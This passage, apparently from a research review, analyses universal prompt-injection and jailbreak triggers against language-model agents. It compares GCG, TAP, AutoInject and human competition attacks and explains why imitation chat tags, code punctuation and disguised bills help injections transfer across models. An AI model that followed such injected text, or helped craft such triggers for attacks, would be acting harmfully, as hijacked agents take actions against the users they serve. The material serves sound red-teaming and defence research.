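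The experiment did not include a trigger optimised on all contexts at once, as in *Neural Exec*, so readers can't tell whether it is better to merge separate triggers or to search for a common one from the start. The test tasks were new, but the rounds were not held out, because the search had used practice tasks with contexts from a range of rounds.

An experimenter could optimise a trigger on rounds 2 to 5 and test it on rounds 6 to 10, then do the reverse. The researchers mention that triggers optimised on later rounds often worked in earlier ones, but they give no figures. Even if that holds up, transfer from early rounds to later ones is still untested. That direction matters most to an attacker, because searching on short practice tasks takes less compute and a real task may run for much longer.

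## Do the results hold for agents that use tools, and for other models?

To succeed against an agent, an injection must make it choose the right tool, supply the right arguments and sometimes complete several steps in order. A trigger that reliably changes what a chat model writes might therefore be much less effective against an agent. It might also fail on any model other than the one it was optimised on, which matters because gradient searches need an open model and many applications run on closed ones.

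### Tailored and universal attacks in AgentDojo

In their *AgentDojo* study, Hofer and colleagues compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. In a *single-task* attack, the attacker knows the user's exact request and the state of the environment, including details such as file names, and searches for an injection for that one case. In a *task-universal* attack, the attacker doesn't know the request and searches for one injection that works across a set of representative tasks. The two searches look for the text x that maximises

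Single-task: P(y | f, x)

Task-universal: Σᵢ P(yᵢ | fᵢ, x)

Here y is the reply the attacker wants, and f is everything in the agent's input that the attacker doesn't control, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions. The universal version keeps the same prefix and suffix as f and y change from case to case.

Hofer and colleagues tried both kinds of attack with GCG, using 15 tokens on each side of the payload, and with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the LLM-guided search that produced readable injections. In each round of TAP, an attacker model (GPT-5) writes three variations of every surviving injection, GPT-5-mini judges the agent's responses, and the program keeps at most the eight best injections. The search stops after five rounds, or earlier if the scores are high enough.

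The targets were GPT-5 and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. The table leaves out Gemma3-4B because a technical problem prevented the researchers from running TAP on it. The GCG results for GPT-5 come from strings optimised on the two open models.

| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | Below 1% |
| GCG, task-universal | 24.1% | Below 1% |
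| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, task-universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

*Learning to Inject*, which used the same 80 task pairs, reports success rates on Qwen3-4B of 11.2 per cent for the bare payload and 9.7 per cent for a payload surrounded by random tokens. The universal GCG strings therefore raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points over the bare payload, and the universal TAP injections raised it by about 34.

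Hofer and colleagues conclude that the meaning of an injection matters more than its exact tokens. Their comparison is a little unfair to token-level search, though, because their version of GCG seems to have searched badly. When they replaced its gradient estimates with random proposals, single-task success on two of the four suites was about 33 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary GCG. They were therefore comparing a capable language model with a token search that was not clearly better than trial and error. A better token search might narrow the gap, but it would also have to be faster, since one universal GCG run took about 22 hours and one universal TAP run took about 2.4.

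TAP did better than the universal GCG strings in most suites, but the GCG strings matched or exceeded it in the office suite.

### Unseen tasks and an unseen domain

The universal attacks were trained on 18 of the 80 pairs, none of them from the travel suite. On Qwen3-4B, the universal TAP injections did nearly as well on the travel suite as on the training tasks. Hofer and colleagues report an average rate of about 21 per cent on the travel suite across Qwen3-4B and GPT-5. The rate on GPT-5 was zero, so the rate on Qwen3-4B must have been about 42 per cent, close to its overall rate of 45 per cent. This is good evidence of generalisation, because the bare payload almost never worked in that suite.

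The universal GCG strings lost more of their success on Qwen3-4B when the tasks were unfamiliar. Hofer and colleagues think the search overfitted to features of the training contexts. This is plausible because the search fitted 30 tokens to 18 cases.

The results for GPT-5 were different. Universal TAP did at least as well on new combinations of tasks from the three training suites as on the training pairs, but it never succeeded in the travel suite. Hofer and colleagues infer that the injections had overfitted to the training domains rather than to particular tasks. They may be right, but travel could also be hard for any attack on GPT-5. Knowing how often single-task attacks succeed on the same travel tasks would help to settle this, because the search for those attacks included those tasks.

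The injections that worked on GPT-5 may explain why success was domain-specific. On Qwen3-4B, a fake order from an administrator often worked at the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and continued with the user's task. The successful attacks on it instead resembled content the agent would normally encounter, such as a bill with payment instructions, or presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before finishing the user's task. Such disguises depend on their surroundings, so even a convincing bill would look out of place in a list of hotels. However, the published examples contain details of particular tasks, so they don't show what the universal injections looked like.

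### How four injections matched 320

The single-task results come from 320 injections, four for each of the 80 pairs. The universal results are just as good, though they come from only four injections per method and model. It seems odd that knowing the user's request and the state of the environment helps so little.

Hofer and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks helps a search escape local optima, which are strings that any small change makes worse even though much better strings exist. This could well be part of the explanation, but the stopping rules may matter too. A single-task TAP search could stop as soon as the judge gave one injection a high enough score. On Qwen3-4B, almost half of the injections the judge counted as successes had failed, so some searches probably stopped with an injection that didn't work. A universal search could stop early only when 80 per cent of its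 training tasks had high scores, so a few mistaken verdicts would matter less.

The result also depends heavily on the attacker model:

| Attacker model | Single-task, Qwen3-4B | Universal, Qwen3-4B | Single-task, GPT-5 | Universal, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.6% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |

With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, universal attacks were much less effective than single-task ones. A general injection was evidently harder to write, and only the stronger attacker succeeded. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each universal figure is an average over four injections, so one lucky search could raise it a lot.

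Hofer and colleagues offer another explanation for why universal attacks work on new tasks. The agent's input already contains the names of the tools, the format for calling them and much of the environment's state. An injection therefore only has to get the model to pursue the attacker's goal, and the model can work out the rest from that input.

One of their side experiments supports this. They ran GCG with either the exact tool call or a sentence agreeing to carry out the goal as the target reply. On a smaller set of tasks, the sentence succeeded in about 13 per cent of trials and the tool call in about 5 per cent. Once the agent had agreed, it could often construct the call itself. TAP's success in the travel suite on Qwen3-4B is also consistent with this, since the agent there had different tools.

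But GPT-5 had the same kind of information in the travel suite, and the universal injections failed there every time, so having the details in the input may be necessary for a general attack but isn't sufficient. The account also can't explain why a universal attack would beat a tailored one, because the agent has those details in both cases. A direct test could use a payload that asks the agent to email a file to Ana, with her address already in the input in half the trials and available only through a further search in the other half. If the account is right, the attack should succeed less often when the agent has to search for the address, and the drop should be larger than when a user openly makes the same request.

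### Five per cent or 30 per cent?

Hofer and colleagues report that the universal TAP attack on GPT-5 succeeded in 4.7 per cent of all trials (about 90 of 1,920). Over four attempts, it succeeded at least once on 30 per cent of task pairs (24 of 80).

Four attempts can't easily turn 4.7 per cent into 30 if each attempt is a single run. The chance that at least one of four runs succeeds is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so the expected share of pairs would be at most

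4 × 4.7% = 18.8%

An attempt therefore probably means all six runs of one injection on a pair, so a pair counts as vulnerable if any of its 24 runs succeeded. Hofer and colleagues don't say this explicitly, but it would make the two figures consistent. About 90 successes across 24 vulnerable pairs would average roughly four successes in each pair's 24 runs.

The single-task attack had almost the same success rate, but it compromised only about 14 per cent of pairs, or 11 of the 80. Those 11 must have averaged nearly eight successes in 24 runs. The universal attack therefore compromised twice as many pairs, but succeeded about half as often on them.

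An attacker who plants one injection that an agent reads once should expect the lower figure. The 30 per cent is not the success rate of any one universal trigger, because the four injections may have succeeded on different pairs. If each worked on six pairs, with no overlap, together they would cover 24.

GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking the user for more details, even when the injection included an instruction not to. This counted as a failed attack in the test. In a real application, some users might answer the question and let the agent continue, so whether the attack succeeds depends partly on how closely users read the agent's questions.

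### From one model to another

The definition of a universal trigger covers only one model, so a trigger could meet it perfectly and still fail on every other model. Transfer between models has to be tested separately, preferably on the same tasks.

Hofer and colleagues took GCG strings optimised on Qwen3-4B and tested them on seven other models without further searching, using 20 task pairs. They included only strings that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, which is why the first row of the table is much higher than the averages of 23 and 24 per cent.

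| Target model | Single-task GCG | Task-universal GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Below 2% | Below 2% |

The strings kept much of their effect within the Qwen family, even on a model almost 60 times as large, but mostly failed outside it. This is probably because the Qwen models were trained in similar ways, since size alone can't explain the difference. The universal strings kept 76 per cent of their success on Qwen3-32B, while the single-task strings kept only 40 per cent. Training a string on many tasks may therefore also make it less dependent on one model. But some of this gap may come from how the strings were selected, because choosing strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B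 favours those that did so by chance.

Hofer and colleagues write that attacks optimised on small open models don't transfer to frontier models such as GPT-5. Their evidence is limited to GCG strings from two models, and the wider comparison used only one of these. They didn't test GPT-5 with the readable TAP injections that worked on Qwen3-4B, though these would probably have done badly too, given how often GPT-5 ignored fake orders. They also note that a search over several source models at once might produce strings that transfer better.

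Pasquini and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Neural Exec*. Triggers that began as random tokens transferred poorly to other models, but they did better than the best handwritten trigger on five fine-tuned descendants of the target model. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights much less than training a new model from scratch, so we would expect this result if the triggers depend on details of the weights. Many companies build applications on fine-tuned versions of public models, so an attacker may only need to guess which public model a company started from.

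### Suffixes learned by reinforcement learning

AutoInject, the method in *Learning to Inject*, doesn't need access to the target's weights. A small language model writes suffixes of up to 30 tokens, which go after a handwritten message that pretends to come from the user. The program tries each suffix on the agent and trains the small model to write more suffixes like the ones with the highest reward:

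R = 0.7s + 0.3u + γc

Here s is 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's goal, and u is 1 if it also completed the user's task. Nearly every suffix fails in the early rounds, so the program cannot learn from s alone. A second model therefore compares each new suffix with the best one so far, and c is the probability it assigns to the new suffix being better. The weight γ starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.1 during the search.

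The paper's main results include attack success rates of 58 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11 per cent on GPT-5-nano, over all 949 *AgentDojo* pairs. The attacks were tailored to each pair, using up to 260 queries, so these rates are not evidence of universality.

Two smaller tests come closer. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, who wrote the paper, trained suffixes against GPT-5-nano on five banking pairs, with three runs per pair, then reused the suffixes unchanged in both tests. The first test kept one attacker goal and used all 16 user tasks in the banking suite. The second used eight new pairs, two from each suite. The last column of the table shows how often a similar handwritten message with no suffix succeeded across the whole benchmark.

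| Target model | One goal, 16 banking tasks | Eight new pairs, four suites | Message alone, 949 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (source) | Not reported | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 48.3% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% | 23.6% |

The first test used a new model but isn't fully held out. Two of the five training pairs used the same attacker goal, and both are among the 16 test cases. The second test contains none of the training pairs, and six of its eight pairs come from other domains.

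In the second test, the suffixes did worse on GPT-5-nano, the model they were trained on, than on any of the other models. Changing the model evidently didn't make them less effective, because GPT-5-nano was the hardest target. *Learning to Inject* doesn't report results for the message without a suffix on these eight pairs, so it isn't clear how much the suffixes contributed, and on GPT-4.1-nano they may have contributed nothing.

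The most surprising results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where suffixes trained in the same way succeeded 1.7 per cent of the time in one test and 55.8 per cent in the other. Both banking pairs in the second test use the attacker goal that nearly always failed in the first. If those two pairs failed about as often again, the other six must have succeeded about 74 per cent of the time. The attacker's goal and the domain therefore seem to matter far more here than whether the search had included them. With only eight pairs, a different selection could have given a very different average.

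*Learning to Inject* compares AutoInject with RL-Hammer, an earlier method that trains a model on 114 banking tasks and then writes a new injection for each pair. On GPT-5-nano, RL-Hammer's average success rate was 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for AutoInject. However, RL-Hammer succeeded only in the domain it was trained on, with both banking pairs successful and none of the six others.

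The paper also counts the pairs that individual suffixes compromised. The best of a recurring family of nonsense suffixes worked on 70 of 949 pairs (7 per cent) with Gemini 2.5 Flash and on only two with GPT-5-nano, so it was far from universal. The 7 per cent is also lower than the 23.6 per cent for the similar handwritten message on the same model, which is odd if the suffix was added to such a message. The paper doesn't explain how it made the count, so the two figures may not be comparable.

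### Attacks written by people

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack had to make an agent take a harmful action and, in most of the 41 scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. The attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their injection. Of the attacks, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include every attempt by beginners and experts alike, so they depend on the participants' skill as well as on the models.

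Most of these attacks came from people rather than a search program, but the competition tested transfer better than the studies of learned strings did. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried each one on up to 15 models, keeping the original scenario and changing only the model. Of these attacks, 2.5 per cent worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 per cent on Qwen3 VL 235B.

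How well attacks transferred depended heavily on which model they had first worked on. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, none succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1 per cent succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to get past strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness that other models share.

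The scenarios may also explain some of the asymmetry. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition, so all the attacks that worked on it come from those 13. Since even a robust model failed in them, they may be easy to attack on every model. Comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenario would remove this problem.

If the asymmetry is real, it may help explain why Qwen-optimised strings failed on GPT-5, since that experiment tested transfer to a model that is harder to attack. AutoInject transferred suffixes from GPT-5-nano to models that were mostly easier to attack, and they worked better. The methods differ so much that this comparison is only suggestive.

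To support their own finding, Hofer and colleagues cite 95 attacks from the competition that worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. This support is limited, since the organisers published those 95 because they had not transferred, so the number doesn't show what share of attacks fail to transfer.

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for universal attacks by grouping successful injections with nearly the same wording. The largest group contained 63 injections, all by one participant, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Versions of this text succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. That is impressive for a handwritten template, but the analysis included only successful injections, so the template could have failed far more often than it succeeded. Testing one fixed version on every scenario and model would give its success rate.

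The newest models in these three studies, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. None of the studies tested a learned universal trigger on a frontier model released in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, though the developers may have published their own tests. Human attackers have had more chances to attack recent models. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition ran again in several rounds between early 2026 and August.

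## What do learned triggers have in common, and why do they generalise?

Most learned triggers look like noise, but Pasquini and colleagues found the same few kinds of fragment in many of theirs. Some resemble the punctuation that ends one block of code and begins another, and others resemble the tags that mark instructions in a model's chat format. These fragments could explain why one trigger works with thousands of payloads, but the evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence that the triggers work.

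### Code fragments and imitation tags

The learned triggers often began with the closing half of a pair of programming symbols, even though there was no opening half to match, and ended with an opening half. Such pairs include brackets and the markers at the start and end of many comments (notes for human readers that the computer skips). The triggers also included words that end a block of code in some languages.

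Pasquini and colleagues interpret these fragments as a compressed form of the handwritten instruction to ignore the surrounding text. Models learn from a mixture of prose and code, so a closing symbol may signal the end of a context even in a soup recipe. The opening symbol after the payload would then make the rest of the recipe look like the start of something separate.

The tags are easier to interpret, because a chat model learns in training that certain tags surround the instructions it should follow. Pasquini and colleagues barred the exact tags from their search because they expected applications to filter them out, but the search produced near-copies anyway. Every trigger for Mistral-7B and Mixtral contained a near-copy, often close to the payload. The triggers for OpenChat3.5 imitated that model's label for the user's turn. The printed Llama-3 trigger contains plenty of code punctuation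 but no obvious imitation of a tag. It was one of the more successful triggers, so a trigger can evidently work without imitating a tag.

None of these fragments is tied to a topic. A closing bracket fits equally well whether the user asks for a poem or a translation, and whether the document is a recipe or a contract. The tags may also generalise because of how the model was trained. The same tags appeared around a wide variety of instructions, so the model learned to obey whatever they contain, and a trigger that imitates them can exploit this.

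The search also favours such fragments because it averages over many cases. Suppose it compares two replacements on five documents, one of which is the soup recipe. Adding the word "tomato" lowers the loss by 1.5 in the recipe but raises it by 0.1 in each of the other four, for an average reduction of 0.22. Adding a bracket lowers the loss by 0.5 in all five. The search keeps the bracket, although "tomato" works better on the recipe.

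Pasquini and colleagues identified the patterns by reading the triggers, and they don't give counts. Without counts, it is hard to tell whether the code fragments are there by chance, because the vocabulary of a model trained on code contains many of them and a random string would contain some too. Comparing each finished trigger with its random starting string would show whether the search had added any. Chance is a poor explanation for the imitation tags, because if ten tokens in a vocabulary of 30,000 could pass for part of a tag, fewer than 1 per cent of random 20-token strings would contain one.

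### Why might a near-copy of a tag work?

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models rely heavily on cues other than the exact tags that mark where text comes from. A model that relied on the exact tags would treat a misspelt one as ordinary text. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called role probes, to detect from a model's internal activations whether it represents text as coming from the user, a tool, its own reasoning or another source. They trained the probes on the same web passages inside each kind of tag, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

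They then used a probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model. When the tags were correct, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average score of 85 per cent for being reasoning. The score was 83 per cent with no tags and 85 per cent with the whole conversation inside user tags. Similarly, on three models, text written in a user's style scored 79 to 88 per cent for being user text even when the tags marked it as the output of a tool.

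If style and tags affect the same internal signal, an imitation tag might affect it too, which would explain why filters for exact tags are not enough. Ye and colleagues also found that a plain statement about who wrote a text can affect the signal, so the signal doesn't seem to require one particular form.

To test whether style affects behaviour, they wrote injections that imitated a model's reasoning, then had another model rephrase them to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style. The success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. The rephrasing could have changed other things, but the drop is large, and the quality of the argument made little difference, with absurd justifications succeeding 60 per cent of the time and plausible ones 63 per cent.

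The link between role confusion and attack success is correlational. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, success rose from 2 per cent among the injections with the lowest measured role confusion to 70 per cent among those with the highest. A clearer or more forceful injection might raise both role confusion and success. These attacks also used readable language, so a jumble of tokens may not affect the probes in the same way. Running the probes on learned triggers would be a fairly easy way to find out.

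### Do different strings serve one function?

The two triggers that differ only in their random seed overlap by 5 per cent, which is one token out of 20. The seed also determined the random starting string, so the two searches began in different places. Pasquini and colleagues show two more triggers for the same model, Mistral-7B, with different lengths or a different split between prefix and suffix. All four triggers have the same average score.

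We should expect little overlap between triggers if many strings work, so finding little does not rule out a common mechanism. With 30,000 permitted tokens, there are about 10⁸⁹ possible strings of 20 tokens. If only one in 10⁴⁰ were an effective trigger, there would still be about 10⁴⁹ of them, and two searches would be very unlikely to find similar ones.

Counting shared tokens also misses similarities in function, because two misspellings of the same tag can have no tokens in common. All four printed triggers contain some imitation of Mistral's instruction tag and have code punctuation at or near the end. This supports the idea that the triggers are different ways of marking the payload as an instruction.

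The equal average scores are weaker support, since the two triggers could fail on different cases and still have the same average. A more direct test would combine the prefix of one trigger with the suffix of the other. If both prefixes end the old context and both suffixes open a new one, the mixed triggers should work nearly as well as the originals. If they work much less well, each prefix probably depends on details of its own suffix, and the resemblance between the strings is less informative.

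Whichever account is right, the triggers are diverse enough that a filter looking for known ones will miss most new ones. Pasquini and colleagues suggest looking for misplaced tags and malformed code instead, though they note that this is harder when the host document contains code.

### Do the features cause the success?

To test their interpretation, Pasquini and colleagues wrote a trigger by hand from the code patterns. It beat the 12 earlier handwritten triggers on all four open models and on an early 2024 version of GPT-4, where its success rate was about five times theirs. The earlier triggers' rate there can't have been above about 20 per cent, and Pasquini and colleagues claim only "some level of transferability", so the new trigger may still have failed in most trials.

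The result shows that reading learned triggers can help a person write a better one. It is weaker evidence about which features matter, because the new trigger differed from the old ones in several ways at once. Its central part came from a learned trigger that had itself started as handwritten text. That part could account for most of the gain, with the brackets and comment markers adding little.

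A second handwritten trigger included an imitation of the instruction tag. On Mistral-7B and Mixtral, the two models that use this tag, it did about as well as the fully learned triggers. This is the closest the paper comes to testing a single feature, and the result fits the idea that the tag matters for these models. However, both handwritten triggers contained a line break, an advantage the learned ones lacked.

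Removing features one at a time would be a stronger test because each comparison would change only one thing. If the success rate fell from 90 to 40 per cent without the imitation tag but stayed at 90 without the comment marker, the tag would clearly matter more in that trigger. Researchers should replace each feature with neutral tokens instead of deleting it, to keep the trigger's length the same. They should also remove features in pairs, because two features, such as a closing bracket and the end of a comment, may serve the same purpose. Removing either one would then have no effect, but removing both might stop the trigger working.

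Subhash and colleagues deleted and shuffled words in an older fixed-output string that makes small language models write racist text. Only the last of its four words, the name of a racial group, has a clear meaning. Racist outputs became less frequent as they deleted words from the left, and the last word alone did not cause them. They also tried all 24 orders of the four words. The string produced coherent racist text in five of the six orders with the meaningful word last, and in one of the other 18.

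This is causal evidence that order mattered for that string, though shuffling also changed how the text split into tokens. The test covers only one string with a fixed aim, so it doesn't show which parts of a payload-carrying trigger are necessary. The method would be easy to apply to such triggers, and success rates over a few hundred payloads would be more informative than a count of offensive outputs.

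### Starting from a handwritten trigger

A search can start from an existing handwritten trigger instead of random tokens. Pasquini and colleagues took the handwritten trigger with the highest average success, removed its line breaks and ran a separate search from it for each of the four open models.

The resulting triggers were easier to read because the searches reworded the original command to ignore earlier instructions but usually left its meaning visible. This is probably because the search changes only a few tokens at a time, so it tends to stay near its starting point. The readable structure also makes these triggers easier for a person or a filter to recognise.

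Triggers optimised from handwritten text did slightly worse than those optimised from random tokens on the models they were optimised for, but better on others. For OpenChat3.5, the trigger that began as random tokens did worse than the best handwritten trigger on two of the three other open models. The one that began as handwritten text beat the handwritten triggers on those models by 170 per cent. An English sentence should have roughly the same effect on every model, while the effect of an odd token sequence may depend on one model's weights or chat format. This could also explain why a random-start trigger still worked on fine-tuned versions of its target model, and why token-level strings optimised on small models failed on GPT-5.

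The comparison of transfer uses one pair of triggers, though, and the searches that began with handwritten text also left out the term that favours triggers with little effect on the host document's apparent meaning, because that term tended to erase the starting text. Leaving it out should make it easier to find an effective trigger, so starting from handwritten text may reduce effectiveness on the target models by more than the small loss measured. Some of the gain in transfer may also come from omitting the term.

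### Do universal strings dominate the model's attention?

In each layer of a language model, attention updates a token's representation with a weighted sum of contributions from the tokens before it. A string could be universal because it supplies most of that sum whatever else is in the input. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* tests this idea on jailbreaks.

The researchers collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model. Each suffix came from a search on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested it on 741 requests. They define a suffix's universality as the share of requests on which it succeeds. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 per cent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 per cent.

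To measure how far a suffix dominates, they looked at the last token before the model begins its reply:

D = ⟨y_s, y⟩ / ‖y‖²

y is the total attention output at that token in one layer, and y_s is the part that comes from the suffix. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The contributions of all the tokens add up to 1, so a score of 0.8 means that the suffix supplies 80 per cent of the output, measured in the direction of y.

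In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other suffixes of similar length, including handwritten jailbreaks. The harmful request contributed much less than usual, and in some layers almost nothing.

The researchers then compared dominance with universality for 350 suffixes, averaging each suffix's dominance over 30 harmful instructions. The rank correlation in layer 20 was 0.55 (95 per cent interval 0.47 to 0.62), where 1 would mean identical rankings. For 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was highest in layer 21, at 0.62 (interval 0.46 to 0.74). The first and last layers of Gemma2 showed no such relationship.

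These correlations are moderate, so many suffixes don't fit the pattern. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2 came from only 300 searches. The researchers added strings from intermediate steps, and two strings from the same search may be near-copies. However, the correlation persisted when the researchers measured dominance only in attempts that the model refused, so high dominance isn't merely a by-product of a successful jailbreak.

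The researchers also blocked attention from the suffix to the final chat-format tokens before the reply in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, and nearly all of the attacks failed. Blocking other routes rarely had this effect. In 300 pairs of successful and failed attacks on the same request, they copied the attention output at those final tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. This is good causal evidence that the suffixes act through those tokens, but a suffix that works on only one request could depend on the same route.

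Two more interventions relate more closely to universality. In the first, the researchers changed the search to reward attention from the suffix to the final tokens, but each search still used only one request. In the second, they weakened the strongest 1 per cent of the contributions from the user's input to those tokens, then reran a fixed set of attacks chosen so that about 60 per cent had succeeded beforehand.

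| Model | Universality, ordinary search | Universality, attention rewarded | Attack success after weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 16.3% |

Rewarding attention made suffixes clearly more universal on two models, but the gain on Qwen2.5 was about as large as the reported margin of error. These results are the best causal evidence for the attention account, although the new objective may also have changed other properties of the suffixes. Weakening the contributions stopped most attacks and lowered scores on two general ability tests by at most about two percentage points. The weakening affected the attacks as a group, so it can't show what makes one suffix more universal than another.

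Starting the search from handwritten jailbreaks, with the ordinary objective, usually increased universality by a similar amount. Those jailbreaks already had fairly high dominance, but they also contained explicit orders to comply, so their meaning could have helped too.

### Would the attention account apply to prompt injection?

In these experiments, the suffix came at the end of the user's message, next to the final tokens it influenced. An injection may be followed by half a document, and the user's task may come after that. A trigger in the middle of a page might need to work through a different mechanism, or to dominate the final tokens from much further away.

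An injection trigger also has to be more selective. It must reduce the influence of the user's task while leaving the payload enough influence for the model to carry it out. A string that suppressed both would produce nonsense or the same reply every time. Rewarding dominance could therefore suit fixed-output strings better than triggers meant to work with different payloads.

Some of the suffixes' effect may also be specific to refusal. They were optimised to make the model begin by agreeing to help, which a model trained to refuse harmful requests would otherwise avoid. That training does not make the model refuse a payload that asks for a poem about the sea.

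Subhash and colleagues, however, looked for disproportionate attention to trigger tokens in DistilBERT, a small classifier, and found no conclusive sign of it. But they measured attention weights, which are cruder than the dominance score, and the model only had to label film reviews. Researchers could test this for injections by measuring the dominance of the trigger, payload and user task separately, then blocking the influence of each in turn. If the attention account is right, more universal triggers should shift influence from the user's task to the payload across many different documents.

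### Are universal strings close to their targets in meaning?

Models represent text as vectors, and texts with similar meanings tend to have nearby vectors. Subhash and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a universal string might be nonsense text whose vector lies in a particular region of the vector space. The string that triggers racist text would then work because the model represents it much as it represents actual racist text, and so continues it with more.

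They tested the idea on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. They compared variants of the string with nine other groups of sentences, including the text the string was optimised to produce, unfamiliar racist text, random sentences and sentences about climate change. For each sentence, they averaged the vectors of its tokens in the model's final layer. They then reduced these averages from 768 dimensions to between 3 and 250 using UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together.

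The string was closest to its target text and to the unfamiliar racist text across several distance measures and settings. Subhash and colleagues warn that compression can give an incomplete picture. The string also contains the name of a racial group, so it could be near racist text simply because they share a subject.

Their two other strings support this concern. One was optimised on claims that the Earth is flat and the other on arguments against vaccination, and both contain words about their topic. Each was close to its target text but also to sentences that argued the opposite. The model's outputs also sometimes supported vaccination or rejected the flat Earth. The distances may therefore reflect a string's topic more than its adversarial effect. Comparing each string with an unoptimised jumble containing the same topical words would help separate the two.

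Replacing the meaningful word in the racist string provides some causal evidence that the model responds to the word's meaning. When Subhash and colleagues substituted the names of other groups, the outputs became offensive about those groups instead. Of 100 random English words tried in the same place, only five led to problematic text. However, these results don't show that the string works by sitting in a particular region of the space.

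The hypothesis also needs changing to cover payload-carrying triggers, which have no single target text to resemble. Their payloads have only one thing in common, which is that the model is meant to treat them as instructions. For a geometric account to hold, the trigger would have to move any payload towards the region where the model represents genuine user requests. The role probes of Ye and colleagues measure something close to this, so their results with readable injections support such an account more than the distances in GPT-2 do.

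### What happens where the gradients agree?

*SEAL* approaches the question from the side of the search. To merge its context-specific triggers, the method has to find a token at each position that suits every context. The paper gives a bound on the harm that a shared token can do:

ΔLⱼ ≤ ⟨ū, E − eⱼ⟩ + ‖uⱼ − ū‖ ‖E − eⱼ‖ + (β/2) ‖E − eⱼ‖²

Here ΔLⱼ is the increase in loss in context j when the shared token, with vector E, replaces the token fitted to that context, with vector eⱼ. The gradient uⱼ measures how small changes to eⱼ would affect the loss in context j, and ū is the average gradient over all contexts. The constant β limits how quickly the gradient can change.

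The first term is the change that the average gradient predicts. The second grows when a context's gradient differs from the average, and the third grows when the new token is far from the old one. A shared token is therefore safest at a position where the contexts have similar gradients, and when its vector is close to those of the tokens it replaces.

The bound follows from its assumptions, but they are restrictive. It covers replacing one token while the others keep the values fitted to that context, but the search replaces many of those too before the trigger is finished. It also assumes that the loss changes smoothly between the old token and its replacement, which may be far apart. The bound applies only to contexts used in the search, so it provides no guarantee for new ones.

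The practical method uses the bound as a guide, ranking the positions within the trigger by how well the gradients agree in direction and searching those with the most agreement first. With this order, the triggers for Qwen-2.5-7B worked at 39 of the 52 positions in the agent's tasks, compared with 29 for a left-to-right search. All ten extra successes came from four of the seven tasks.

The researchers changed the order of replacements and observed a different result, which tests the search procedure but doesn't directly show that gradient agreement makes a trigger general. Each replacement affects later choices, so any change of order can lead to a better or worse string by chance. Testing several random orders, and one that starts where the gradients agree least, would show whether agreement explains the difference.

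There is weaker evidence that staying close to the fitted tokens helps. At each position, the method considers only the K tokens nearest to the average of the fitted ones. The success rate was 60 per cent with K = 1, 75 per cent with K = 2, and between 67 and 71 per cent with K = 4, 6 or 8. The results for K = 2 and K = 8 differ by two successes out of 52, which is too few to show that closeness helps.

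Even if gradient agreement predicts which triggers generalise, it would not explain why the gradients agree. They may agree because the contexts share a chat format, or because the model processes the end of a passage in much the same way everywhere. If either is true, the trigger positions with the most agreement should tend to end up with imitation tags and closing symbols. Researchers could check this in existing *Neural Exec* triggers by computing the gradients for a few hundred payloads and documents, without searching for new strings.
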